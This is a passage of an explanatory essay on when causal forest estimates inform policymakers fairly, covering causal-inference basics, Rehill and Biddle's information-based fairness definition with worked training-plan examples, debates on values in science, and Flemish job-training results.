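# When a causal model informs a policymaker fairly: a definition, its tests in six policy studies, and the difficulty of complex models

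## How a causal model estimates who gains from a policy

Causal machine learning is a family of statistical methods that estimate how much a policy changes people's outcomes and how that effect varies between different kinds of people. The policy may be a training course for jobseekers, an extra year of compulsory schooling or a cash grant. These methods search large datasets for the groups that gain most and least, whereas older evaluation methods usually give one average for everybody or compare a few groups that the analyst picked in advance.

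An official usually reads the estimates and then decides what to do. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, call a model used this way fair when it gives the decision-maker the information needed to judge accurately which outcomes are just. Applying this standard requires some knowledge of what the estimates measure, how a model produces them and where they go wrong. Governments have little experience with these models. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, identify only one government use, a study of student wellbeing and later results in the high schools of the Australian Capital Territory, but many more academic evaluations.

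### Potential outcomes and three kinds of average

Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the policy and Y(0) without it. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). If a jobseeker would work eight months of the next year after a training course and six months without it, the effect of the course is two extra months of work.

Nobody can observe that figure, because the jobseeker either takes the course or does not, and the data contain only the outcome that follows. If W = 1 for people who get the policy and W = 0 for the rest, the recorded outcome is Y = W·Y(1) + (1 − W)·Y(0), and the other potential outcome is missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

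Averages are within reach, because the outcomes of some people can stand in for the missing outcomes of others. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean among people who share given characteristics x, such as age, sex and schooling:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A group average is coarser and covers everyone in one category, whatever their other characteristics. The table shows all three for 1,000 imaginary jobseekers, with months in work over the following year as the outcome.

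| Jobseekers | Number | Mean months with training | Mean months without | Effect | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 200 | 7 | 4 | 3 | CATE |
| Women 40 and over | 300 | 5 | 4 | 1 | CATE |
| Men under 40 | 300 | 8 | 6 | 2 | CATE |
| Men 40 and over | 200 | 5 | 5 | 0 | CATE |
| All women | 500 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | Group average |
| All men | 500 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 | Group average |
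| Everyone | 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 | Average treatment effect |

Women gain more than men on average, but men under 40 gain twice as much as women aged 40 and over. The overall effect of 1.5 months differs from the effect in each of the four detailed rows.

A CATE is an average, although software often labels it an "individual" effect. People with identical records can respond differently for reasons the data do not contain. As Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) point out in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, the CATE is the best estimate of a person's effect that any model can give.

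### Confounding, and when data identify an effect

Comparing people who took a course with people who did not can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A confounder is a variable that affects both who gets the policy and the outcome. Suppose caseworkers send 80% of the under-40s in the table to training but only 20% of the older jobseekers. Trained jobseekers would then average 7.08 months in work and untrained ones 4.56, a gap of 2.52 months, although the true average effect is 1.5 months. The gap is too wide because younger people would have worked more even without the course and also gain more from it.

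Randomisation removes the problem. If a lottery decides who gets the course, the trained and the untrained differ only by chance, and the difference in their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. Without a lottery, the analyst has to assume that the data include every confounder, so that among people with the same characteristics x, who gets the policy is as good as random. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. It holds in the imaginary example because the caseworkers' choices depend only on age. Comparing trained and untrained people within each of the four rows gives 3, 1, 2 and 0, and weighting these by row size gives 1.5 again. No test can confirm the assumption in real data. The *grf guide*, grf-labs' manual for the most widely used causal forest software, calls it something the analyst chooses "to live with depending on domain knowledge".

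Three further conditions apply. First, every kind of person must have some chance of getting the policy and some chance of not getting it, which is called overlap. If caseworkers send no one over 60 to a course, the data contain no information about its effect on people over 60. Second, one person's outcome must not depend on whether others get the policy. This fails if graduates of a course take jobs that other jobseekers would have had. Third, the characteristics in x must date from before the policy began, because adjusting for something the policy changed, such as motivation after the course, can bias the estimate.

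### The causal forest, step by step

Most of the policy studies in this field use the causal forest. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced the method, and *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) gave it the form that the grf software now uses. The causal forest builds on the decision tree, which uses yes-or-no questions about people's characteristics to sort them into small groups, called leaves. A random forest combines hundreds or thousands of these trees, each grown on a different random part of the data.

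The analyst first fits two nuisance models, used only to remove confounding. One predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics, ignoring treatment, m(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The other predicts the person's chance of treatment, or propensity score, e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x). By default both are ordinary random forests, and each person's prediction comes only from trees grown without that person's data. In a randomised trial, the analyst can use the known probability of treatment instead of the second model.

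Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves two residuals for each person, one for the outcome and one for treatment. Take the men under 40 in the table, 80% of whom get training. Their predicted outcome is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 months. A trained man who works eight months has an outcome residual of 0.4 and a treatment residual of 0.2. An untrained man who works six months has residuals of −1.6 and −0.8. In both cases the outcome residual is twice the treatment residual, so regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals recovers the true effect for this group, two months. IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* describes the same four steps (predict the treatment, predict the outcome, take residuals, regress) as double machine learning, a method for estimating average effects. Its main advantage is that small errors in the models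 that predict treatment and outcome have little effect on the final estimate.

This centring matters more when there is confounding. Athey and colleagues simulated 800 people with ten characteristics. When confounding and varying effects were both present, centring cut the forest's mean squared error from 0.192 to 0.091. It made almost no difference when effects varied but there was no confounding.

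Next the trees grow. An ordinary decision tree splits a group where the split most improves the prediction of outcomes. A causal tree splits where estimated effects differ most, choosing the question that maximises

n_L · n_R · (τ_L − τ_R)²

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of people on each side of the split and τ_L and τ_R their estimated effects. In the table, a split by sex scores 500 × 500 × (1.8 − 1.2)² = 90,000. A split by age, with effects of 2.4 and 0.6 months, scores 810,000. The tree therefore splits on age first and may turn to sex afterwards.

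When this search compares many candidate splits, chance has often widened the gap in the one with the largest apparent difference, so an estimate from the same people exaggerates that difference. The usual remedy, known as honesty, uses half of each tree's data to determine the splits and the other half to estimate effects within the leaves. This leaves fewer people for each task. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests without honesty. The disadvantage was largest where effects differed strongly and the data were rich enough to reveal the differences. They recommend deciding case by case whether to use honesty.

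Honesty does not guarantee accuracy for every group either. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) proves that single causal trees grown by the standard splitting rules often produce leaves with very few people, even in a randomised trial where the policy has the same effect on everyone. Estimates in those leaves can be far off while the average error over the population stays small. The mathematical guarantees for causal forests avoid this problem by assuming that every split leaves at least a fixed share of people on each side, which the standard rules do not ensure. A forest averages over many trees and is steadier than any one of them, but good average accuracy is still weak evidence about the estimate for one small group, which may be the estimate a policymaker wants.

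The last step turns the trees into an estimate for a given kind of person x. For each person i in the data, the software records how often i lands in the same leaf as x across all the trees, with more credit for sharing a small leaf. These frequencies are the forest weights α_i(x), and they add up to one. For a woman of 35, the largest weights go to people who resemble her in the characteristics on which the trees split most often, such as age in the example above. Likeness in characteristics that the trees seldom use counts for little. The forest then repeats the residual regression with these weights:

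τ̂(x) = Σ α_i(x) · (Y_i − m(X_i)) · (W_i − e(X_i)) / Σ α_i(x) · (W_i − e(X_i))²

### Averages from the forest, and the doubly robust score

A policymaker seldom needs an estimate for one exact combination of characteristics. More often the question is about women, or the long-term unemployed, or everyone. Averaging the forest's CATEs over such a group is a poor method, because their errors are large and do not cancel out. The standard tool is the doubly robust score, which gives each person the value

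Γ_i = μ₁(X_i) − μ₀(X_i) + [W_i / e(X_i)] · (Y_i − μ₁(X_i)) − [(1 − W_i) / (1 − e(X_i))] · (Y_i − μ₀(X_i))

Here μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The first difference is the outcome model's estimate of the effect. The remaining terms correct this estimate using the model's errors, with more weight on people whose treatment status was unlikely given their characteristics. The mean of Γ_i over a group estimates that group's average effect.

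The score remains unbiased if only one of the two nuisance models is wrong. Take the women under 40, whose true average with training is seven months and whose chance of training is 80%. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts six months. The trained women then exceed the prediction by one month on average. They make up 80% of the group and each has a weight of 1/0.8, so the correction adds back exactly one month. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right and the treatment model wrongly puts the chance of training at 50%. The prediction errors then average zero, so the correction is zero whatever the weight. A bias remains only when both models are wrong. With a prediction of six months and a chance of 50%, the corrected figure is 6 + 0.8/0.5 = 7.6 months instead of seven. The bias is proportional to the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are small. The score does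 not correct for a confounder missing from the data, because both models are then wrong.

The forest's CATE is calculated separately from the doubly robust scores. In their paper on transparency, Rehill and Biddle describe the CATE as a weighted average of these scores, but grf estimates it from the residual regression. The scores are used to estimate group averages and to learn rules for assigning people to programmes.

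A worked example from grf-labs uses data from a trial that randomly assigned Brazilian high schools to a financial education programme, with about 17,000 students at 850 schools. The programme raised scores on a test of financial proficiency by 4.35 points (standard error 0.52). The forest's estimates varied from student to student, but ranking students by those estimates did not reliably identify the ones who gained more (p = 0.65). In a regression of the doubly robust scores on four characteristics, the estimated gain was 0.73 points lower for girls (standard error 0.53) and 1.20 points lower for students from families on cash transfers (standard error 0.65). Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the data are too noisy to rule either out. An official who saw only the point estimates might be too confident that the programme serves girls and poor families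 worse.

The one group that stood out was the fifth of students with the lowest scores on an index of financial autonomy, who gained about 1.1 points more than average. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the test statistic of 3.2 suggests, because the analysts chose the index after seeing results from the same students.

The tutorial chapter *HTE I* warns against several shortcuts for the same reason. A wide spread of estimated effects may be noise, and a narrow spread may mean only that the sample is too small. The trees may often split on a variable only because it correlates with one that matters. A sounder check is to rank people by estimates from trees that did not use their data, divide them into fifths and estimate the average effect in each. This check found real differences in the chapter's example, a survey experiment that varied whether a question about public spending said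 "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The wording shifted answers by about 44 percentage points in the fifth at one end of the ranking and 21 in the fifth at the other.

### Predictive models and their fairness rules

Most machine learning in public administration is predictive. A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or how long a jobseeker will stay out of work, but not how a policy would change that outcome. Ranking people by their predicted outcome can give a quite different order from ranking them by how much they would gain from a policy. Without training, both groups of women in the table would work four months, so a model that predicts this outcome ranks them equally, although the younger women gain three times as much from the course.

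A causal model is also harder to check than a predictive one. An analyst can test a predictive model by setting some people's data aside, predicting their outcomes and counting the errors. Wager and Athey note that estimates of treatment effects can't be tested this directly, because no dataset contains anyone's true effect to compare with the estimate. Confidence in a causal forest therefore depends much more on statistical theory and on the assumptions about confounding.

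Researchers have written many fairness rules for predictive models, mostly for models whose output determines whether a person gets something, such as a loan, a job interview or a place on a course. The simplest rule leaves the sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, out of the data. Statistical parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group, so that P(D = 1 | A = a) is equal for all values a of the attribute A, where D = 1 is a favourable decision. Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals. It requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership causes, such as schooling or place of residence, had changed accordingly. Satisfying one fairness rule can make it impossible to satisfy another.

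If the attribute is left out, other variables can still act as proxies for it. Rehill and Biddle give the example of a model that has no data on race but still penalises people for living in a majority-black zip code. The same can happen in a causal forest. Suppose that 450 of the 500 women in the table worked part-time in their last job, but only 50 of the 500 men did, with the same proportions in both age groups. The average effect of training is then 1.74 months for part-timers and 1.26 for everyone else. Without the column for sex, a split on part-time work still reproduces 0.48 of the 0.6-month difference between women and men. The output would show a difference between part-time and full-time workers, but not that it comes from sex.

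Deleting sex from the data can also bias the estimates. If caseworkers consider sex when they assign training, and sex also affects employment, then removing it from the nuisance models creates an unmeasured confounder. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) explains that the trees used to find differences in effect in the final forest do not need every confounder among their variables, because good nuisance models already remove the confounding. An analyst can therefore keep sex in the nuisance models and leave it out of the trees, though part-time work would remain in the trees as a proxy for sex.

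## The proposal: fairness as the information needed for a value judgement

An analyst who leaves sex out of a causal forest hides whether women or men gain more from a course. Leaving sex out makes sense if that difference should not influence the decision. Rehill and Biddle argue that it is usually a mistake when an official reads the estimates before deciding, because an official who wants to treat women fairly has to know whether the course works less well for them. Their definition of fairness builds on this division of labour, in which the model provides estimates and the official decides.

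### Direct and indirect power

A model has direct power when its output determines a decision, as when a credit model rejects every applicant below a set score. It has indirect power when it informs a person who decides. For example, an evaluation might show that a training course helps younger jobseekers most, but a minister or official still has to decide what to do about it.

Rules such as statistical parity suit models with direct power, where one output is plainly good for the person and the other bad, as when a bank grants or refuses a loan. An estimated treatment effect is not in itself good or bad for anyone. If the estimate shows that a course does little for migrants, the government may drop them from it, redesign it or put more money into it, and these choices would affect migrants very differently.

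Rehill and Biddle use a model of the policy cycle from an Australian handbook to show how much usually happens between an estimate and a decision. Five steps separate an evaluation from the next decision: identifying issues, analysing policy, choosing instruments, consulting and coordinating. During these steps people can weigh values and consider options that no one has evaluated. A causal forest that compares several programmes could pick the best of them, but it could not add a new one. The cycle is an ideal, and governments often skip the evaluation. The UK National Audit Office reported in 2021 that only 8% of major spending initiatives had robust evaluation plans.

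Causal models can also be used to make decisions directly. The clearest case is a policy tree, a short decision tree that is learned from estimated effects and assigns people to programmes. Suppose a linguistic minority gains little from a course because its members barely understand the language of instruction. An official who learns of the low estimate can look for the cause and pay for teaching in another language. A policy tree that allocates places by estimated gain would exclude the minority and leave the language barrier in place.

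Rehill and Biddle therefore accept conventional fairness rules for policy trees. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) applies such a rule in an employment setting. It first transforms the data to remove the dependence between sensitive attributes and the characteristics relevant to the decision, and then fits the tree.

Which of the two kinds of power a model has depends on how officials use it as well as on formal authority. An official who accepts every estimate without question, out of automation bias, gives the model direct power in practice. And predictive models sometimes only advise a judge or caseworker.

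### How flawed evidence leads to an unfair decision

Rehill and Biddle base their account of what can go wrong on a 2016 review of the ethics of algorithms by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, which Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues later updated. The 2016 review lists six concerns. The epistemic ones are about the evidence an algorithm produces, and the normative ones are about the effects of acting on that evidence. Traceability, the ability to hold someone responsible, applies to both. The examples in the table are illustrative.

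| Concern | Kind | Example from an evaluation of a training course |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Epistemic | The sample is too small to show whether migrants gain less than others |
| Inscrutable evidence | Epistemic | The estimates come from thousands of trees, and no one can explain why those for migrants are low |
| Misguided evidence | Epistemic | A missing confounder makes the course look useless for migrants |
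| Unfair outcomes | Normative | The government closes the course to migrants who would have gained from it |
| Transformative effects | Normative | Jobseekers lose privacy or choice as officials rely more on data about them |
| Traceability | Both | No one can establish whether the analyst, the software or the minister caused a mistake |

When a model has indirect power, an official decides how to act on its evidence. The official can consult other sources and apply a standard of fairness subtler than a formula. Flawed evidence can still lead to an unfair outcome if the official cannot detect the flaw. Rehill and Biddle describe three ways a decision shared between a model and an official can turn out badly.

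One problem is poor modelling, such as an estimate biased by confounding. The remedy is better causal analysis, but causal machine learning may also make poor analysis more common. If the software seems able to remove any confounding, researchers may use whatever data they have instead of running an experiment. Rehill and Biddle call this a substitution effect. They argue that a biased study can be worse than none, because officials who know they lack evidence can turn to other methods, such as interviewing participants.

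A model's structure can also influence what its reader decides. A causal forest searches for differences between people, so its output can lead an official to ask who should get the programme. An official who sees only a good average effect may never think of restricting eligibility, but may do so after seeing groups ranked by effect, even if the differences are trivial and everyone benefits. In some studies of household energy use, researchers have used causal forests to withhold a nudge from households with low estimated effects, although it might have helped them slightly. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of officials reacting this way to causal models. They infer the risk from research on how people use predictive models.

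In the remaining case, the model gives an excellent picture and the official allows for its weaknesses, but the decision is still unjust. Rehill and Biddle put this outside the scope of their definition because the fault lies in the official's values, and better evidence would not fix it. An analyst who adjusted the estimates to prevent a bad choice would take over a judgement that belongs to the official, and would do so by providing inaccurate information.

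Under this proposal, the fair outcome is the one that best matches the decision-maker's own judgement of what is fair. A causal model is unfair when faults in its evidence keep the decision-maker from reaching that outcome. Unequal treatment can therefore be fair, as when an official with accurate information reserves a course for women as a matter of justice. The same restriction would be unfair if the official chose it because of a misleading estimate that the course does little for men.

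### Two training plans

An invented example shows how a choice can depend on what the official learns. A government must choose between two training plans. Group A makes up 90% of participants and group B 10%. The figures are the true effects, in extra months of work per person.

| | Group A (90%) | Group B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +4 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Plan 2 | +3.5 | +2 | 3.35 |

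An official who counts every month equally should choose plan 1. Another official may give more weight to group B, perhaps because its members are poorer. Let w be the welfare weight of group B, meaning how much the official counts a month gained by one of its members relative to a month gained by a member of group A. The two plans are then worth

Plan 1: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × w × (−1) = 3.6 − 0.1w

Plan 2: 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × w × 2 = 3.15 + 0.2w

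Plan 2 is better when w is above 1.5. An official with a weight of 2, for example, values plan 1 at 3.4 and plan 2 at 3.55.

If the evaluation gives only the averages, every official sees 3.5 months against 3.35 and chooses plan 1. This is the wrong choice for the official with a weight of 2, although both averages are correct.

Equalising the estimates across groups would cause the same mistake. The official would then see 3.5 months for everyone under plan 1 and 3.35 under plan 2. Plan 1 would look better at any weight, and the official would not see that members of group B lose a month of work under it. Rehill and Biddle call this kind of adjustment "anathema" to models whose purpose is to find differences. They add that sensitive attributes are often the ones an evaluation should examine, because they tend to mark entrenched disadvantage.

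Some officials would refuse to trade one group's gain against another's loss, but they would still need to know how each plan affects each group. One might reject any plan that leaves a group worse off, which rules out plan 1 however much group A gains. Another might ask why group B loses, discover that the classes clash with its members' part-time jobs, and commission a third plan.

### A test of adequacy

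The definition can yield a test, although Rehill and Biddle do not propose one. A report could be called adequate for a given welfare weight if it leads an official with that weight to the choice that the true effects would support. It is adequate for a range of weights if this holds for every weight in the range. In the example, a report that gives only averages is adequate for weights below 1.5 and inadequate for weights above it.

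The weight at which the better plan changes is

w* = (s_A · d_A) / (s_B · d_B)

where s_A and s_B are the groups' shares of participants, d_A is group A's advantage under plan 1 (0.5 months) and d_B is group B's advantage under plan 2 (3 months). This gives 0.45/0.3 = 1.5.

If a report overstates group B's effect by a month under both plans, d_B is still 3 and every official still chooses correctly. But if it gives d_B as one month instead of three, w* rises to 4.5, and the report misleads every official with a weight between 1.5 and 4.5. Causal forests can easily make this second error when a group is small. If the trees seldom split on membership of group B, the estimates for its members rely heavily on data from people in group A.

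Sampling error also makes w* uncertain. Suppose the standard error of d_B is 1.2 months and, for simplicity, d_A is known exactly. The 95% confidence interval for d_B runs from about 0.65 to 5.35 months, so w* could lie anywhere from 0.84 to 6.9. The evidence supports plan 1 for officials with weights below that range and plan 2 for those with weights above it. It doesn't settle the choice for officials with weights in between, and they couldn't tell this from a report that omitted the interval.

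No report based on real data can guarantee the right choice at every weight. It is more practical to ask how often a reporting method leads to the wrong plan and how large the resulting loss is. Choosing plan 1 by mistake loses 0.15 weighted months per participant at a weight of 2 and 1.35 at a weight of 6. Analysts can measure such losses in simulations, where they set the true effects themselves.

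### Fair predictions and just decisions

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, make a similar distinction for predictive models. They treat fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may follow a just rule, on the grounds that good borrowers deserve credit. Its decisions are still unfair if the algorithm systematically underestimates how often women repay.

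Their standard for predictions, error fairness, requires prediction errors to be statistically independent of every characteristic of the people concerned, including those that the law does not protect or the data do not contain. As a partial check, they suggest regressing the errors on the characteristics in the data. The share of variance explained, R², should be close to zero. A low R² does not prove error fairness, because the errors may still depend on characteristics that were not recorded.

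Whether a decision rule is just depends on a principle such as equality, desert, need or efficiency, and these principles can conflict. Kuppler and colleagues give an example with two units of a good and three candidates, who would gain two, three and four points respectively from receiving one. The efficient allocation gives the units to the candidates who would gain three and four points. Outcomes are most equal if the units go to those who would gain two and four points, because of the candidates' starting positions. The Gini coefficient, which is zero under perfect equality, is 0.05 for this allocation and 0.24 for the efficient one.

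Like Rehill and Biddle, they oppose altering estimates to correct an injustice. If past discrimination has lowered women's chances of finding work, accurate predictions will reflect that. The correction should be made in the decision, for instance through a rule that gives women priority for support.

A report can still meet one standard and fail the other. If an evaluation overstates the effect of plan 1 by one month for everyone, its errors do not depend on group membership, so it passes the test of error fairness. But plan 1 now appears to give group A five months and group B none, and w* rises from 1.5 to 6.75. Every official whose w lies between those values would choose the wrong plan. A constant error can therefore change the choice between programmes, although it leaves the order unchanged when people are ranked for a fixed number of places, the case Kuppler and colleagues mainly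 consider.

Error fairness is also hard to check in a causal model because the R² test requires true treatment effects, which no dataset contains. An analyst can look for uneven errors in the nuisance models, but finding none would not show that the estimated effects are right.

The two accounts also differ on authority. Kuppler and colleagues call a rule just only if it approximates a principle that its makers can defend to everyone affected, whereas for Rehill and Biddle the decision-maker's own judgement is enough.

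### Deference, measurement and scope

That deference is the most obvious weakness of the definition. If an official who gives group B no weight reads an accurate report, sees the harm and chooses plan 1, the model still counts as fair. Rehill and Biddle answer that they do not regard all ideas of fairness as equally correct, but that a statistical method should not choose among them. Hiding the group effects would not protect group B, since both the averages and the equalised estimates favour plan 1. Rehill and Biddle admit that deferring to officials kept them from examining some dangers, such as a government using a model that nobody understands to avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision.

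Requiring the report to be adequate over a range of weights partly answers the objection, because the report then has to serve people other than the official in charge. Carrier (2021), a philosopher of science, similarly recommends that experts giving scientific advice of any kind work out several policy packages for different social goals without endorsing any. In the example, a published report could show that plan 1 is better for weights below 1.5 and plan 2 for weights above. A minister who chose plan 1 would then have to defend giving group B a low weight, and opponents could use the report's figures to argue back.

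Whose values should count is a separate question. Schroeder, in *Thinking about Values in Science*, distinguishes two standards for judging the values in scientific work, one from ethics and one from political philosophy. The ethical standard is whether the values are right, while the political one can be whether they come from people with a legitimate claim to decide, such as the public or its representatives. Deference to officials is easiest to justify on political grounds, but that justification weakens when the officials aren't accountable to anyone.

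A practical drawback of this definition is that it has no metric. An auditor can calculate statistical parity from a list of decisions, but has no comparable way to measure whether a model gave an official enough information. Rehill and Biddle attribute this to policy evaluation having no clearly adverse outcome. The adequacy test only partly fills the gap, because it requires a list of options, a range of weights and, strictly, the true effects. With real data, an analyst can estimate w* and its uncertainty, which is useful to an official, but cannot certify the model as fair on that basis.

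The definition may also cover too much, since any biased regression could mislead a policymaker. Rehill and Biddle recognise this "maximalist" reading and reply that opacity sets machine learning apart. People who cannot follow how a model works can criticise it only as far as they understand it, so they defer to it. This creates a responsibility gap between what a system does and what anyone could reasonably be expected to know about it.

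Opacity is a good reason to watch complex models more closely, but in the two-plan example, two simple and correct averages mislead the official without any machine learning. It would be more consistent to accept that a simple evaluation can be unfair in the same sense, and that opacity makes the fault more likely and harder to find. Rehill's thesis, *Essays on public policy evaluation with the causal forest*, also emphasises what users can learn from a model, arguing that usability, the ability to draw insights from the estimates, is a bigger problem in policy evaluation than accountability to the people affected.

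### Whether facts and values can be separated

The proposal assumes that the analyst can supply facts and leave the values to the official, which philosophers have disputed for decades. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should take stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

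The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who states a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so must again decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but repairs it for policy advisers. Advisers have to communicate their results in some particular form, and Steele holds that for practical reasons they cannot do so without value judgements. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, maintains that scientists can avoid such judgements by wording their findings carefully and making the uncertainty explicit, and gives the Intergovernmental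 Panel on Climate Change as an example. However, Schroeder reports broad agreement among philosophers of science that good science involves value judgements, and Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift towards giving values from outside science more influence at every stage of research.

An analyst who chooses the confidence level for a causal model's results in effect decides how much risk of error an official should accept. In the example of the two training plans, a 95% confidence interval leaves the choice open for weights between 0.84 and 6.9, while an 80% interval leaves it open only for weights between 0.99 and 3.1. For an official with a weight of 4, the choice would be open at the 95% level, but plan 2 would be recommended at the 80% level.

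Betz's approach works fairly well here. The analyst can drop the single cut-off and give the probability that plan 2 is better at each weight. If the sampling error describes the uncertainty about the true effect, that probability is about 73% at a weight of 2 and 94% at a weight of 4. The official can then decide how much certainty to demand. But Rudner's reply still applies. The probabilities depend on a standard error of 1.2 months and on the assumption that no confounder is missing, and someone has to judge that these are sound enough for the probabilities to be published.

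Other judgements are made earlier, in choosing what to measure. Kuppler and colleagues give the example of a hospital that allocates treatment by medical need and measures need by past spending on treatment. Poorer patients spend less than equally ill richer patients, so the figures understate their need before any model uses them. Measuring months in work is open to a similar objection if an official cares about income or job security. Comparing groups A and B, rather than dividing the participants another way, also determines which losses the official can notice.

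An evaluation therefore cannot be free of value judgements. For the proposal, it is enough that the analyst's judgements are visible and that the official can see how the result changes under different ones. Reporting results for several outcomes, groups and levels of certainty would partly meet this condition, although each addition makes the report harder to read.

### How researchers use causal forests

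The best evidence for the claim that causal models are usually used to inform people and seldom to make decisions is *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill 2024), a review of 133 peer-reviewed studies published up to April 2024, most of them in economics and health research. Only 11 of the studies used their estimates to derive a rule for who should get a treatment. These rules were mostly simple cut-offs that treat anyone whose estimated effect is above some value, and only one study, of job training in Flanders, fitted a policy tree. Researchers generally used the rules to understand how effects vary, with "little discussion of actually implementing policies".

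This supports the claim for academic research, though governments and companies may behave differently. Companies already use similar models to decide which customers get a discount. In 2023, Rehill and Biddle knew of no government that had handed decisions to a causal model. Research on doing so has continued, and Bearth and colleagues published their method for fair assignment rules in September 2025. If governments adopt such rules, they will use more causal models to make decisions directly, and the definition will cover fewer models.

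The review also shows what a reader of these studies typically gets to see. A study could use several of the formats below.

| Format | Studies | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of effects across key variables | 58 | How estimates change with, say, age or income, often without confidence intervals |
| Variable importance | 35 | Which variables the trees split on most, but not whether effects rise or fall with them |
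| Histogram of individual estimates | 33 | How widely the estimates spread, with noise and real variation mixed together |
| Average effect by rank of estimated effect | 26 | Whether people with high estimates really gain more, if the analyst tests this on separate data |
| Best linear projection | 12 | How effects vary with chosen characteristics in a linear regression, with standard errors |

The most common formats often leave out the uncertainty, which an official with a welfare weight near w* particularly needs. Rehill warns that this can also mislead researchers if they pick out a striking group from a graph and test it on the same data. Many of the samples are small, which makes such chance findings more likely. Rehill suggests testing whether effects vary at all before looking for the groups that differ.

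Checks on the causal assumptions were also uncommon. Of the 133 studies, 72 relied on measured characteristics to remove confounding. Only 23 reported a test of overlap, and 18 ran a placebo test, in which the analyst looks for an effect where there should be none, such as on an outcome from before the policy began. Nearly all of these tests concerned the average effect, so a study can pass them and still have a badly confounded estimate for one small group, such as group B in the example.

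## Job training in Flanders and the United States: what a difference between groups means

Only one study in Rehill's review fitted a policy tree. It evaluated courses for unemployed people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Its results by country of birth and knowledge of Dutch show how much an official can learn from sensitive attributes. A study of Job Corps, an American training programme, shows how easily an official could misread a difference between groups.

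### Who gained from training in Flanders

*Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) uses the records of the Flemish public employment service to follow people aged 21 to 55 who lost a job and claimed unemployment benefit between December 2014 and June 2016. Of the 73,582 people who met the study's criteria, 3,640 started one of three programmes within nine months. The table gives the average effect of each programme on months in work over the next 30 months, compared with no programme.

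| Programme | Participants | Average length in months | Effect in months of work (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational training | 1,305 | 3.8 | +3.4 (0.5) |
| Long vocational training | 1,220 | 7.2 | +1.0 (0.5) |
| Orientation training | 1,115 | 1.1 | −1.4 (0.5) |

People search less for jobs while they are on a course, so every programme reduces participants' employment at first. Economists call this the lock-in effect. It lasted longest for orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation, probably because 45% of participants went on to another programme within three months. By the end of the period, all three programmes had raised the chance of having a job, by about 15 percentage points for both kinds of vocational training and 5 for orientation training.

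These places were not assigned at random, so the estimates are reliable only if the data include every confounder. Cockx and colleagues had 54 characteristics for each person, including records of work, unemployment and sickness going back to 1991, but no past earnings. They used a modified causal forest, a variant that can compare several programmes at once and penalises splits that do little to reduce selection bias. They gave each non-participant a simulated start date and dropped those who had left unemployment by then. About a quarter of the non-participants joined a programme later, so the estimates compare starting training now with not having started yet.

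The study also included placebo tests, which showed no sign of confounding among people born abroad. It could not evaluate two programmes that matter here. Intensive counselling failed the placebo test. Dutch courses, the programme aimed most directly at migrants, failed the overlap condition because almost everyone who took them was a foreigner with limited Dutch, and too few similar people had gone without them.

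Short vocational training gave people born outside Belgium 5.8 more months of work, compared with 2.1 for people born in Belgium, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. In a finer breakdown, the gain was 5.8 months for people from Eastern European Union countries, 4.6 for people from Turkey or Morocco and 2.8 for Belgians. (The Belgian figure differs between the two analyses.) People who knew no Dutch gained 3.7 months more than the average participant, or about seven months in all. Orientation training reduced the average person's time in work by 1.4 months. Its estimated effects were slightly positive for the two groups who knew the least Dutch, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

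The lock-in effect explains part of this pattern, because a four-month course takes little working time from someone who was unlikely to find a job soon. But the differences by origin and language remained in months 22 to 30, long after most courses had ended, so lock-in cannot be the whole explanation.

Chance could also explain some of the differences. Cockx and colleagues tested about nine characteristics for three programmes, and at the 10% level two or three of those tests would be significant even if no effects differed. The effects on total months in work differed significantly only by origin and language, and not in every programme. The estimates for the other programmes follow the same pattern, which makes chance less likely. However, recent migrants are also the most likely to know little Dutch, so the differences by origin and by language are largely the same finding.

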